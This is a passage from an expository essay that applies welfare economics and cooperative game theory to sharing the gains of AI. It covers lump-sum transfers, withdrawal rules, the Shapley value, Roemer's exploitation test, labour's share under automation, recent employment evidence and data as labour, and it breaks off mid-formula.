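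Some lump-sum transfers give people no reason to misreport their characteristics. The chapter points out that a tax that fell as a person's tested IQ rose would give everybody a reason to do their best on the test, but it would take the most from those with the least earning power. Equal payments also work, since there is nothing to misreport. Hammond, in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, gives conditions for large economies under which resistance to both false reports and side trades leads to transfers that don't depend on individual characteristics. But equal payments cannot reach most targets, because they give an A and a B the same amount.

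Even a uniform tax is hard to run. Britain's poll tax of the late 1980s was nearly uniform, and people avoided it by moving house without telling the authorities. Unofficial figures put their number as high as a million. A worldwide scheme would need a register of everyone on Earth, and if it paid grants instead of collecting taxes, people would be tempted to register twice.

### Holdings people can conceal or destroy

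Chips, data and electricity are easier to count than ability, but their owners can still hide them. Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1979 that every allocation mechanism is vulnerable to withholding if it is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than they would be with just their endowment. *Manipulation via Withholding* (Yi, 1991) extended the result to all efficient mechanisms, including those that leave some people worse off. The result holds even if people can recover only part of what they withheld.

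*Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments* (Lahiri, 2008) gives an example in which destroying or hiding part of an endowment benefits a trader in an ordinary market without transfers. One trader has 2 units of a first good, another has 1 unit of a second good, and both want the goods in combination. If the first trader offers both units, the first good is plentiful, its price is 1, and the trader's payoff is 2. If the trader destroys one unit, the price of the remaining unit rises to 3.8, and so does the trader's payoff. Hiding the unit instead raises the payoff to 5.5, because the trader can use it afterwards.

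The gain comes from moving the price, so only a trader who is large relative to the market can gain much. Lahiri notes that the effect is very small in a competitive economy. A firm that owns a large part of the world's AI chips could expect to gain more than a household with a laptop.

Transfers give even the smallest owner a reason to hide part of its endowment. Suppose that one A among many hides 8 of its 9 units of AI service and reports an endowment of $(1,5)$. It now looks like a B, so it receives 4 instead of paying 4. With a budget of 10, it buys 1 unit of AI service and 9 units of everything else, then adds the hidden 8 units to reach $(9,9)$. Its utility is 9, compared with 5 for an honest A and 7 if there had been no transfer. Destroying the 8 units instead would leave it with $(5,5)$, the same as an honest A, so good auditing would remove the temptation.

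It would not stop owners from leaving the market strategically. In one of Thomson's examples, three people trade two goods, and the first two end up with 120 units of one and 280 of the other between them. If the second instead stays out of the market with an endowment of $(100, 100)$, prices change and the first ends up with $(57.5, 185)$. When the two then pool their goods, they have 157.5 and 285 units, more of both than when they both traded honestly, even though nobody has misreported anything.

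### Who could impose the transfer

A national government can tax residents who would rather not pay, but no institution has that power over all the world's owners of AI resources, some of which are states.

The shared AI could refuse service to principals who don't make their transfers, but this threat can't support a transfer larger than what they would lose. In the two-type example, an A who loses all access to trade still has 6.71, so the threat can support a transfer of at most 0.58. Trade restrictions like those in some treaty proposals face the same limit, since an A can get 6.71 without trade. To collect 4, somebody must be able to take AI service away from the As, or must have controlled it from the beginning. An AI that could seize data centres would be very different from one that principals join because it serves them.

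Better information might help with the other half of the problem, because a capable system would probably be good at finding physical holdings. Data centres use a lot of power, so an AI that compared electricity records with chip shipments could detect the 8 units that A hid. The work on lump-sum taxes described above is about human governments, so applying it to an AI planner is an extrapolation.

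Ability is a harder case. *Optimality and Comparability* notes that people's choices reveal something about them only until people see a connection between those choices and their taxes. If an AI based transfers on skill, and estimated skill from the way people worked with it, skilled people would have a reason to work badly. It could use records from before anyone knew about the transfers, but this would work only once and only for traits that don't change.

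Perfect information would also leave open what skilled people owe, which no amount of data can settle. In the numerical case, an AI that knew everyone's ability could collect 3 from every skilled person, and none could avoid the transfer by pretending to be unskilled. Each skilled person would then have a utility of 0.81, lower than an unskilled person's and lower than the 1.34 they would have had without the transfer. According to the textbook chapter, many people think it unfair for some to gain from superior innate ability, and many also think people should keep some of what their effort earns.

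### Why no particular target follows

The second welfare theorem and core convergence can look like a complete argument together, since one makes a target reachable and the other makes it stable. Step by step, they lead to less than that:

1. Choose any efficient division that meets the theorem's conditions, such as 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 2 and 8.
2. By the second welfare theorem, some lump-sum transfer makes that division a competitive equilibrium.
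3. If the endowments after the transfer are what coalitions may take with them, the division is in the core, however large the economy becomes.
4. The first three steps work equally well for every target on the list, so they cannot be a reason to choose one over another.
5. If the endowments before the transfer are what coalitions may take, only 7 and 3 survives in a large economy. But neither theorem contains the premise that those endowments are the right ones to use.

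The fifth step also covers leaving endowments alone, since setting every $T_i$ to zero is as much a choice as setting a transfer to 4. Efficiency is no reason to prefer zero, because some efficient divisions include slavery or starvation.

A defender of the existing endowments might reply that they are at least real. If an A can leave with $(9,5)$, designers who ignore this will lose the As. That is a good reason to expect trouble from a transfer of 4, and perhaps to settle for less. But it doesn't show that the As are entitled to the difference, just as a debtor's ability to flee the country doesn't cancel the debt.

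The difficulty of lump-sum transfers doesn't justify the status quo either. Planners lack some of the information these transfers require, so they have to use taxes that people can partly avoid, and the avoidance wastes resources. This puts some efficient allocations out of reach. Whether moving towards equality is worth the waste depends on how much the inequality matters, which is the judgement the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary. Hammond considers the second theorem the only one of the two that could be of practical interest, unless someone can justify the existing distribution of wealth ethically. But he argues that transaction costs do much to undermine its practical significance, and that limited information constrains an economic system even more.

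## What a departing coalition is allowed to take with it

Whether the As would accept a transfer of 4 depended on what they could take if they left. A withdrawal rule specifies which resources a coalition controls if it refuses the common arrangement. In the theorems so far, people leave with their endowments, so in practice an endowment is whatever the withdrawal rule lets its holder take. Property law provides such a rule for land and machines. A shared AI would also need one for harder cases, such as a model that several countries paid for but that runs on chips in only one.

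### A farm with one landlord

The effect of a withdrawal rule shows up in the characteristic function $v(S)$, which gives the total that a coalition $S$ can secure by itself. One number per coalition is enough if people measure their gains on a common scale, such as money, and can pay each other freely. If $N$ is the set of all players, a division that gives $x_i$ to each player $i$ is in the core when

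$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S$$

In *Ownership and the Production Function* (1967), Shapley and Shubik use this method to compare ownership systems under a simple production function: feudalism, a capitalist with landless peasants, small landowners, a village commune and corporate ownership.

Suppose a farm yields a crop worth 6 with one labourer, 10 with two and 12 with three. There are three labourers and a fourth person who doesn't work. If the fourth person owns all the land, a coalition of this landlord and $\ell$ labourers can produce a crop worth $f(\ell)$. A coalition without the landlord has no land and produces nothing, so its $v(S)$ is zero.

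The landlord and any two labourers can produce 10 without the third, so no labourer can get more than 2 in the core. The core also includes the division in which the landlord keeps all 12 and the labourers, who do all the work, get nothing. The labourers can't block this division on their own because they have nowhere to work, and no coalition with the landlord can produce more than the 12 the landlord already has. The same argument holds for any farm with one landlord on which more labour never reduces the crop.

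This core doesn't shrink to the competitive outcome when more labourers arrive, because the landlord remains a large player. If each labourer were paid what the last one adds, each would get 2 and the landlord 6, but that is only one end of the core.

### The Shapley value

Since the core can contain so many divisions, economists often use a rule that picks one. The Shapley value pays each player their average marginal contribution over all orders in which players could join. If $P_i$ is the set of people who arrive before player $i$ in a random order, the payment is

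$$\phi_i = E\left[\,v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\,\right]$$

The landlord is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last, adding 0, 6, 10 or 12 respectively. The average is 7, which leaves 5 for the labourers, or about 1.67 each.

*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) lists four properties that together single out this rule. The rule distributes all of $v(N)$, pays interchangeable players equally, pays nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition, and, when two games are added together, pays each player the sum of their payoffs in the two games. None of these properties mentions ownership, but they all take $v$ as given, and the landlord gets 7 because $v$ is zero for any group without the landlord.

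The value isn't always stable, either. Suppose one labourer could bring in the whole crop of 12. The market wage would then be zero, since two of the three labourers add nothing, but the value would still give each labourer 1 and the landlord 9. The landlord and one labourer would get 10 between them, but they could leave and produce 12. The value is always in the core if the game is supermodular, which means that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it.

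### The same people and land under other rules

To compare ownership systems, one also has to know what a coalition can produce on part of the land. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, assumes that small plots are less efficient. If a coalition holds a fraction of the land, it gets that fraction of what its labour would produce on the whole farm:

$$v(S) = \frac{\text{land held by } S}{\text{all land}} \times f(\text{labour in } S)$$

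This formula applies whether the farm is divided among small landowners or held by a village commune. A commune could let people who leave take an equal share of the land, or it could make them give up their claim. Thomson distinguishes these two rules for a common stock.

| Who can take land when leaving | $v$ of the three labourers | Value to the non-worker | Value to each labourer | A labourer's range in the core |
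|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord takes all of it | 0 | 7 | 1.67 | 0 to 2 |
| Each labourer takes a third | 12 | 0 | 4 | 2 to 5.33 |
| Each of the four takes a quarter | 9 | 1.75 | 3.42 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Nobody takes any | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 to 12 |

The people, their skills and the crop are the same in every row, yet the non-worker's share ranges from 0 to 7 under the same supposedly neutral division rule. If nobody can take land when they leave, every coalition smaller than the whole village gets nothing, so every division of the 12 is stable, including one that gives it all to a single person. Stability therefore doesn't protect any member of a commune that forbids taking land, even though such a commune may look egalitarian.

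All four games have stable divisions. In a RAND memorandum, Shapley and Shubik show that every exchange economy has one if people's utilities are continuous, concave and measured in money. The existence of a stable division is therefore no evidence that the initial ownership is right.

One weakness of the comparison is that it assumes ownership doesn't affect what the farm can produce. *Rights and Production Functions* (Jensen and Meckling, 1979) redefines the production function so that it depends on the property and contracting rights within which a firm operates. On this view, labourers who own the land might bring in a crop of 11 or 14. A new withdrawal rule would then change the total crop as well as its division, and nobody could infer the new total from the old farm's output.

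### Shapley's formula for many small owners

One can't list every order of arrival for millions of owners, but having so many makes the calculation simpler. Let person $i$ hold $c_i$ of the total land $C$ and supply $\ell_i$ of the total labour $L$. When a fraction $t$ of a very large population has arrived in random order, those present almost certainly hold close to $tC$ of the land and supply close to $tL$ of the labour, which makes them a small-scale copy of the whole society.

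If person $i$ arrives at that moment, their land raises the group's share of all land by $c_i/C$, which adds $\frac{c_i}{C} f(tL)$ to output. Their labour adds $\ell_i$ times the extra output from a unit of labour, $f'(tL)$, scaled down by $t$ because the group has only that fraction of the land. Since every moment of arrival is equally likely, the value is the average over $t$:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{c_i}{C}\, f(tL) + \ell_i\, t f'(tL)\right] dt$$

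Integrating the labour term by parts gives Shapley's formula:

$$\phi_i = \left[A\,\frac{c_i}{C} + (1-A)\,\frac{\ell_i}{L}\right] f(L), \qquad A = \frac{1}{L f(L)} \int_0^L f(\ell)\, d\ell$$

Each person receives a fraction of the total crop equal to $A$ times their share of the land plus $1-A$ times their share of the labour. $A$ is the fraction of the area under the production curve when the curve is drawn in a box as wide as the total labour and as high as the total crop. It is 1/2 if output is proportional to labour, and 2/3 if output grows with the square root of labour. If the curve rises steeply and then flattens, $A$ is close to 1. A breakaway group would then rarely be short of labour, so what a person adds depends mostly on their land. If output stays low until nearly everybody works, $A$ is close to 0 and land ownership hardly matters.

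With $A = 2/3$, someone who supplies 1% of the labour and owns no land gets a third of 1% of the crop. Someone who supplies the same labour and owns 10% of the land gets 7%. If the second person's land went to the first, their shares of the crop would swap. Technology determines $A$, but not the ownership shares $c_i$. If machines replace most labour, $A$ rises towards 1, and the division of output depends almost entirely on who owns the machines.

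The formula also fits the single landlord, whose share is $A$. Unlike the version of core convergence with production, it doesn't require constant returns to scale. In the square-root case, half the population with half the land and labour produces only about 35% of the full crop. A group that left a shared AI and took half the chips might well face a similar loss. But the formula describes an average that seems fair, and coalitions could still reject the division it gives.

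### Roemer's test of exploitation

The economist John Roemer used withdrawal rules to define exploitation. Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, restates his test, which concerns alienable assets, meaning productive things that one person can hand to another, such as land and machines. A coalition $S$ is exploited, and everyone else is exploiting, if three conditions hold:

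1. $S$ would be better off if it left with its per-capita share of alienable assets.
2. The others would be worse off if they left with their per-capita share.
3. The others would be worse off if $S$ left with the assets it now owns.

Suppose the labourers on the farm with one landlord earn the market wage of 2 each. Together they get 6, but with three quarters of the land they could produce 9. The landlord gets 6, but would get nothing with a quarter of the land and nobody to work it. If the labourers left without any land, the landlord would again get nothing. So the labourers are exploited, even though they earn the highest wage in the core.

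If the labourers could leave only with what they now own, they would get nothing, and no wage would count as exploitation. Roemer's 1982 scheme uses this rule to test for feudal exploitation. Serfs count as exploited under it because they could support themselves on their own plots but must also work for a lord. The rule is also the ordinary blocking test with private endowments, so the landless labourers cannot block a division that gives them nothing. The test for socialist exploitation instead gives a departing coalition a share of everyone's skills as well as of alienable assets. Nobody can leave with a quarter of someone else's skill, so this test is purely hypothetical.

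No division can satisfy both rules on this farm. The labourers have reason to leave with their per-capita share of the land unless they get at least 9. But the landlord, alone or with two of the labourers, can block any division that gives the labourers more than 6.

The third condition requires the exploiters to depend on the exploited. If a rich group and a poor group have no dealings with each other, the rich lose nothing when the poor leave with what they have, so there is no exploitation by this test, however unjust the gap. A population would be in this position if an AI company didn't employ it, sell to it or use its data. It might have a strong claim to a share of AI, but Roemer's test wouldn't establish that claim.

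Economies of scale cause another difficulty. One labourer who left with a quarter of the land would produce only 1.5, less than the wage of 2. Two labourers who left with half the land would produce 5, more than their joint wage of 4. By the test, no single labourer is exploited but any two together are, which is odd if exploitation happens to individuals.

Another critic, the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, objected that the test leaves out force, which he argued is part of exploitation. Roemer gives an example in which nobody is forced. Andrea has a big machine and Bob a small one, and Bob could meet his needs by working alone. Andrea offers him a wage for working her machine that lets him meet the same needs with less labour, and she lives off the profit. Roemer considers Bob exploited, but says this depends on the initial distribution being unjust. He thinks exploitation comes from the unfair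 distribution of productive assets, so he prefers his approach to the traditional Marxist focus on the relationship between worker and capitalist.

That answer makes the test less useful for finding the right endowments. If Andrea had a just claim to the bigger machine, the same wage for the same work would not be exploitation. The test can therefore show exploitation only if someone has already judged the initial distribution unjust.

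Roemer also came to ask whether a fair share of assets is equal per head or proportional to the labour a person performs. On the farm, the labourers can take three quarters of the land under the per-capita rule, worth 9 to them, and all of it under the labour rule, worth 12. He notes that Marxists might object to the labour rule because some workers are more able or skilled than others.

### A firm that outsiders partly own

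A departing coalition can take a plot of land or a chip with it. It is less clear what the coalition can do with a 30% share of a company, or of an AI system that several states built together.

*Core equivalence theorem with production* (Xiong and Zheng, 2007) explains that earlier theories of the core either gave every coalition its own technology or let shareholders control a fraction of a divisible one. *Marginal Productivity Theory versus* (2025) points out that the law does not recognize ownership of a production function. A company can own chips, buildings and the file that holds a trained model, but no one can hold legal title to 30% of the ability to turn them into AI services.

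Xiong and Zheng instead treat shares as binding on their holders. If a firm uses 10 units of electricity to produce 6 units of AI service, someone with a third of the shares must contribute a third of the electricity and receives a third of the service. A coalition can change a firm's plans only if it has enough votes under the firm's rules, and whatever it does must leave outsiders able to meet their obligations.

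*Interactive Blocking in Arrow-Debreu Economies* (Xiong and Zheng, 2008) gives an example of how outsiders might respond. Ms. 1 starts with one unit of good 2, Mr. 2 starts with one unit of good 1, and each owns half of a firm that turns $k$ units of good 1 into $\sqrt{k}$ units of good 2. Each person's utility is the product of the amounts they consume. Under the proposed division, the firm uses 1/9 of a unit of good 1 to produce 1/3 of a unit of good 2. Ms. 1 gets the bundle $(2/3, 1)$, with a utility of 0.667, and Mr. 2 gets $(2/9, 1/3)$, with a utility of 0.074.

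If Mr. 2 stopped trading with Ms. 1 but kept his half of the firm, he would consume $(17/18, 1/6)$ and have a utility of 0.157. But Ms. 1 would have to contribute 1/18 of a unit of good 1, and she has none, so his plan is impossible unless someone else in the economy can supply her.

The example adds a second couple with a firm of their own. If Mr. 2 carries out his plan, the three outsiders have 5/6 of a unit of good 1 and 5/2 units of good 2 between them. Depending on how they divide this, they might do better to abandon their shares and pool their original goods, which would give each of them a utility of 0.222. The first firm would then lose their supplies and could not carry out the production his plan requires. If the outsiders divide what he leaves them equally, each gets a utility of 0.231, so all three have no reason to leave together.

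Ms. 1 and the other man could still pool one unit of each good and get 0.25 each. Mr. 2 can prevent this with a plan that gives the other man almost everything and the two women almost nothing. The other man then gains nothing by leaving, and the women have none of good 1 without him. Nobody can upset the plan, though it is unfair to the women.

Xiong and Zheng prove that the core still converges to the competitive equilibria when outsiders can secede in these ways, under assumptions about preferences and production. One assumption is that everyone prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle missing at least one good. Convergence therefore doesn't require every coalition to have its own copy of the technology, though it does depend on how much damage a departure can do.

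Their earlier paper considers a harsher rule: if anyone secedes, nobody can use the technology. To keep the outsiders from leaving, a coalition would have to ensure that they don't lose any amount of any good through the firms they partly own. Production always uses something up, so if everyone owns part of a firm, no coalition that leaves anyone out can meet this condition. Every Pareto efficient division is then in the core, including one that gives everything to one person, and adding more people doesn't shrink the core. A shared AI would lose market-like stability if any founding state could shut it down for everybody by leaving.

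Letting shareholders walk away from their obligations creates a different problem. Ms. Big owns 51% of a firm and Mr. Small owns 49%. She chooses a plan that requires inputs he can't supply, so he loses his shares and she gets the whole firm. Xiong and Zheng give an economy in which the core fails to converge under every rule in a broad class that permits this kind of default. A treaty for a shared AI could create the same problem if the largest members decided how many chips or how much power members had to supply, and those who fell short lost their shares.

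Shares also carry votes, which people can trade. Shubik's *The General Equilibrium Model with Joint Ownership of the Corporation* takes up voting stock and the core. In Demichelis and Ritzberger's *A general equilibrium analysis of corporate control and the stock market* (2011), investors trade shares before they can vote on the firm's production plan, so they buy and sell partly to influence the vote. At least one equilibrium in the model always leads to an ownership structure that supports competitive behaviour. If people can trade shares in a shared AI, the withdrawal rule must specify whether a coalition's holdings are those its members had originally or those they have bought since.

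### Using, withholding and destroying

In the ordinary definition of blocking, people take their resources away and use them. They can also agree not to use them. Suppose that the three labourers promise to work for the landlord only as a group. A landlord with one or two labourers can then produce nothing, so $v(S)$ is zero for every coalition short of all four people. The game is now the one in which nobody can take any land, and the labourers' total value rises from 5 to 9. They own no more than before, but the landlord can no longer play them off against each other. (Shapley describes a similar tactic among traders who have too many gloves of one kind, where two of them leave the market to make the rest scarce.)

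Destroying someone else's resources changes $v$ in another way. Suppose an AI firm can earn 6 alone, a country with cheap electricity can earn 2 alone, and together they can earn 12. The Shapley value gives each what it could earn alone plus half of the gain from cooperation, so the firm gets 8 and the country gets 4. Now suppose the country can blockade the firm's site, which would cut the firm's earnings from 6 to 1 and cost the country 1.

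If $v$ records what a player can secure whatever the others do, the firm's $v$ falls from 6 to 1. Its lowest payment in the core falls by the same amount, and its Shapley value falls to 5.5. The country gets 6.5, although it can run no more chips than before.

Shapley warns that such figures are too pessimistic when threats hurt those who make them, and suggests using a modified characteristic function by the economist John Harsanyi. With two players, Harsanyi's method is based on the difference between what they would earn without an agreement, and each player chooses actions that move this difference in its favour. The firm would be ahead by 4 without the blockade, but a blockade would leave both with 1 and reduce the difference to zero. The country therefore threatens the blockade, and the two divide the 12 equally.

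If the blockade cost the country 6 instead of 1, the country would end up at −4, and the firm would be ahead by 5. The country would do better not to threaten, so the division would return to 8 and 4. The cruder method would still give the firm 5.5 because it ignores that cost.

Harsanyi's method measures bargaining power more accurately, but it doesn't show that anyone should be rewarded for being able to do harm. When carrying out the blockade hurts the country less, a withdrawal rule that counts the blockade gives that country 2 more than a rule that ignores it. This would give other countries a reason to acquire the ability to impose a blockade.

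## Labour and data as starting holdings

Most people have no data centre to withdraw from a shared AI and no means of blockading anyone else's, but they could withhold their labour and the data they produce. How much blocking power this gives them depends on whether labour and data count as theirs, and on how much an AI economy would lose without that labour and data.

### Skill as property and skill as luck

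The usual argument that people own their labour starts from the body. If nobody else may decide what a person's hands do, it seems to follow that the person owns the work those hands do. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to argue that a tax on earnings from work is on a par with forced labour, because it makes people spend some of their hours on other people's purposes. Those who distrust self-ownership can appeal to contribution instead. The crop on the one-landlord farm would rot if nobody harvested it, so the labourers have a claim that a hungry bystander lacks.

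The case against counting labour as a starting holding is that talent is a matter of luck. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their place in the distribution of natural talents, or the family that taught them to make an effort. What a skill earns also depends on other people. A translator may be as good as they were ten years ago and earn much less, because software now does most of the job.

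The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because people can oppose forced labour without believing that workers may keep everything they earn. The right to refuse work is enough for blocking, since anyone who has it can leave and take their labour with them, whether or not they are entitled to all the proceeds. A government can seize a chip and run it without the owner's help, but it can't use a surgeon's skill without the surgeon's cooperation.

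### Dana, Eli and the value of a day

Economists call a division of goods envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's bundle, a test of fairness that avoids comparing people's happiness. *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors* (Kranich, 2017) notes that when people only exchange goods, such a division is easy to find by giving everyone an equal share and letting them trade. Everyone then chooses from the same budget, so nobody has reason to envy anyone, and the outcome is efficient. This argument for equal endowments does not always extend to production. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Fairness* (Pazner and Schmeidler, 1974) showed that there may be no efficient and envy-free division once people with different skills have to produce the goods.

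To see the difficulty, suppose Dana and Eli each have one day to divide between work and rest. Dana produces 10 units of goods in a full day's work, and Eli produces 1. Dana would give up a full day's rest for anything above 8 units, and Eli for anything above 4. For part of a day, all these amounts shrink in proportion. If both are to receive some goods, the efficient arrangement is for Dana to work all day and Eli to rest all day, because she produces more than the 8 units she requires for a day's work and he produces less than the 4 he requires.

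That leaves 10 units to divide. Dana has no rest, so she envies Eli unless she gets at least 8 units more than he does. Eli envies Dana if she gets over 4 units more than he does, so every division leaves at least one of them envious. For example, Eli is envious if Dana gets 9 units and he gets 1, and Dana is envious if she gets 7 and he gets 3. They could avoid envy by resting all day and producing nothing, but both would prefer the division that gives Dana 9 units and Eli 1.

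The trouble arises because the more productive person is also the more reluctant to work. If Dana wanted only 4 units for a day and Eli wanted 8, a division of 8 and 2 would be efficient and free of envy. Kranich mentions a general condition of this kind, which the economist Thomas Piketty found for simple technologies. Kranich also proves that the conflict disappears when the shared inputs are raw materials that nobody consumes directly. An equal claim to minerals is therefore easier to reconcile with efficiency than an equal claim to skill, because nobody has to buy back a mineral deposit in order to rest. (Kranich doesn't think that no-envy is enough even there. If one person cares only about one product, a plan could devote every resource to the other product and give it all to somebody else without causing envy.)

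Economists have proposed other fairness tests for economies with production, and two of them give opposite answers about Dana's skill. "Income fairness" prices everyone's time at what it could produce and gives everyone the same budget. Dana's day costs 10 and Eli's costs 1, so each of them gets half of 11, or 5.5. Eli buys a full day of rest for 1 and 4.5 units of goods with what remains. Dana works all day and gets 5.5 units. If she spent her whole budget on rest, she could afford only 55% of her day and would have to work the other 45% without getting any goods.

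The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981) imagines shipwreck survivors who auction an island's resources among themselves, using equal numbers of clamshells as money. If the auction included their labour, talented survivors would have to bid for their own time against everyone who could profit from it, while those with no marketable talent could buy their leisure cheaply. Dworkin called this problem the slavery of the talented.

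Dworkin proposed asking how much insurance against low earning power people would buy if they didn't know what their own talents would fetch, and setting taxes to match the premiums. People would keep control of their labour but lose part of the income from it. The scheme still requires finding out who is skilled, so people have a reason to hide their abilities, as they do under lump-sum transfers.

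The economist Hal Varian's "wealth fairness" treats the skill as Dana's. Eli may complain about her bundle only if he would accept it together with the task of producing what she produced. He can't make 10 units in a day, so he has no complaint even if she keeps all of them. Dana keeping all 10 is also the only stable division when each of them may leave with their own labour, since she can produce 10 units alone. Both tests select efficient outcomes, and they disagree only because one treats Dana's ability as common property.

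### Labour's share when machines do more of the work

Counting labour as a person's own is worth little if production no longer needs it. The landlord model gives a simple measure of this, with the owner of AI systems and machines in the landlord's place. Suppose that $L$ workers produce

$$f(L) = L^a, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

The exponent $a$ is roughly the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. If every product requires a fixed mix of tasks, and each task takes a fixed fraction of spending, $a$ can stand for the fraction spent on tasks only people can do, so automation lowers $a$.

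Under competition, each worker receives what the last worker adds, which is $f'(L) = aL^{a-1}$. All the workers together receive $L \cdot aL^{a-1} = aL^a$, a fraction $a$ of output. Under the Shapley value, with many workers, the owner's fraction is the relative area under the production curve:

$$A = \frac{1}{L \cdot L^a}\int_0^L \ell^a\, d\ell = \frac{1}{1+a}$$

The workers get the rest, $a/(1+a)$.

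| $a$ | Labour's share under competition | Labour's share under the Shapley value | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 37.5% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 28.6% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 16.7% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.1% | 7% |

Shapley notes that the competitive wage can be above or below the Shapley value, depending on the shape of the curve. With this curve, the wage is always higher. It is also the most the workers can get in the core, as it was on the one-landlord farm. The choice between the two rules matters less as $a$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, because at 0.1 both give labour about a tenth of the output.

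A smaller share need not mean lower pay. If total output grows from 100 to 1,000 while $a$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, competitive pay rises from 60 to 100. Workers would be richer but much less able to disrupt production by leaving.

Even at $a = 0.1$, the formula gives zero output without workers. A union of every worker would therefore be as indispensable as the owner, and the Shapley value would give each side half. The union would lose this power only if machines could run without people. Suppose machines can produce 90 of the 100 units alone. The union can then deny the owner only 10 units, and its Shapley value falls from 50 to 5. The power of a universal strike therefore depends less on how many jobs AI takes over than on whether any essential job still requires people.

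### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 can and cannot settle

Labour's share of output in the United States has fallen to a record low, though most of the fall came before generative AI. Workers in nonfarm businesses received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share in a series that goes back to 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly at 54 to 57% since 2010. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) attributes the decline to weaker bargaining power, technology and globalisation. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says that the country's surprising productivity gains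 so far also predate AI.

In the model, a falling share could mean that $a$ has fallen or that workers receive less of what their labour adds. The difference matters because stronger unions could reverse a loss of bargaining power but would do much less about a fall in $a$.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

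Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, and a year earlier this gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, and pay has hardly adjusted.

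Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. This matters for blocking power because applicants who are never hired, unlike employees, cannot threaten to stop work. If the pattern lasts, labour's power could shrink, starting with entry-level jobs, while those already in work notice little.

Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google attributed the original 2025 finding to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a weaker pattern, and they call their facts descriptive rather than causal.

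SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and found that chatbots had barely changed earnings or hours. These findings are compatible, because average pay among people with jobs can hold steady while firms hire fewer beginners. On this evidence, $a$ may have started to fall for some entry-level work, but nobody has shown that it has fallen for labour as a whole.

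Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe where a much larger fall could lead. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states depend on human work. Unions lose leverage when AI can do their members' jobs, and consumers lose it when they no longer earn wages. People might stay rich in absolute terms, through shares or public payments, while they gradually lose influence over what the economy does. In a worse case, they could no longer afford land or energy because AI systems would outbid them.

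Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario contains almost no resistance. All its feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious conflict. Historically, people have organised against changes they saw coming. The landlord model supports part of this objection. Workers who expect $a$ to fall have good reason to act while a strike by half of them would still cut output by a third, rather than wait until it would cut only 7%. They would need to win something lasting, such as ownership or a constitutional right, because a promise of high wages would be hard to enforce once the owners no longer needed their labour.

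### Who produced the data

Current AI systems learned mostly from things people wrote, drew, coded and rated. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that technology companies treat such data as capital, a by-product they are free to collect, when it is closer to work. They propose paying people for useful data and having unions of data workers bargain for them, since a single user faces a handful of very large buyers. They also expect payment to improve the data, because people have little reason to take care over something they give away.

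The argument from contribution is at least as strong for data as it is for ordinary labour. A model that has learned to answer medical questions depends on people who wrote medical texts, and most of them never agreed to its training. Self-ownership further supports claims to a voice, a face or a medical record, which seem to belong to a person more closely than a set of film ratings does.

It is often hard to say who a piece of data belongs to. A conversation has at least two authors, and a genome reveals facts about cousins who never took a test. A film rating is useless to a recommender system without millions of other ratings, and the company designed the form that collected it. If several people can each claim the same record, crediting it in full to all of them would make their endowments add up to more than exists, which the definition of the core rules out.

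Data also differ from chips and labour when somebody leaves. Withdrawing a chip leaves the others with one chip fewer, but when a writer withdraws an essay, the developer may still have a copy, and the writer can offer another to a competitor. A departing coalition can therefore have the right to use its data elsewhere without being able to deprive the others of them.

### One person's data and a million people's

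A formula for how language models improve with more data shows why individuals have so little leverage. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with $N$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and $D$ tokens of training text (words or parts of words), the average error in predicting the next token is roughly

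$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

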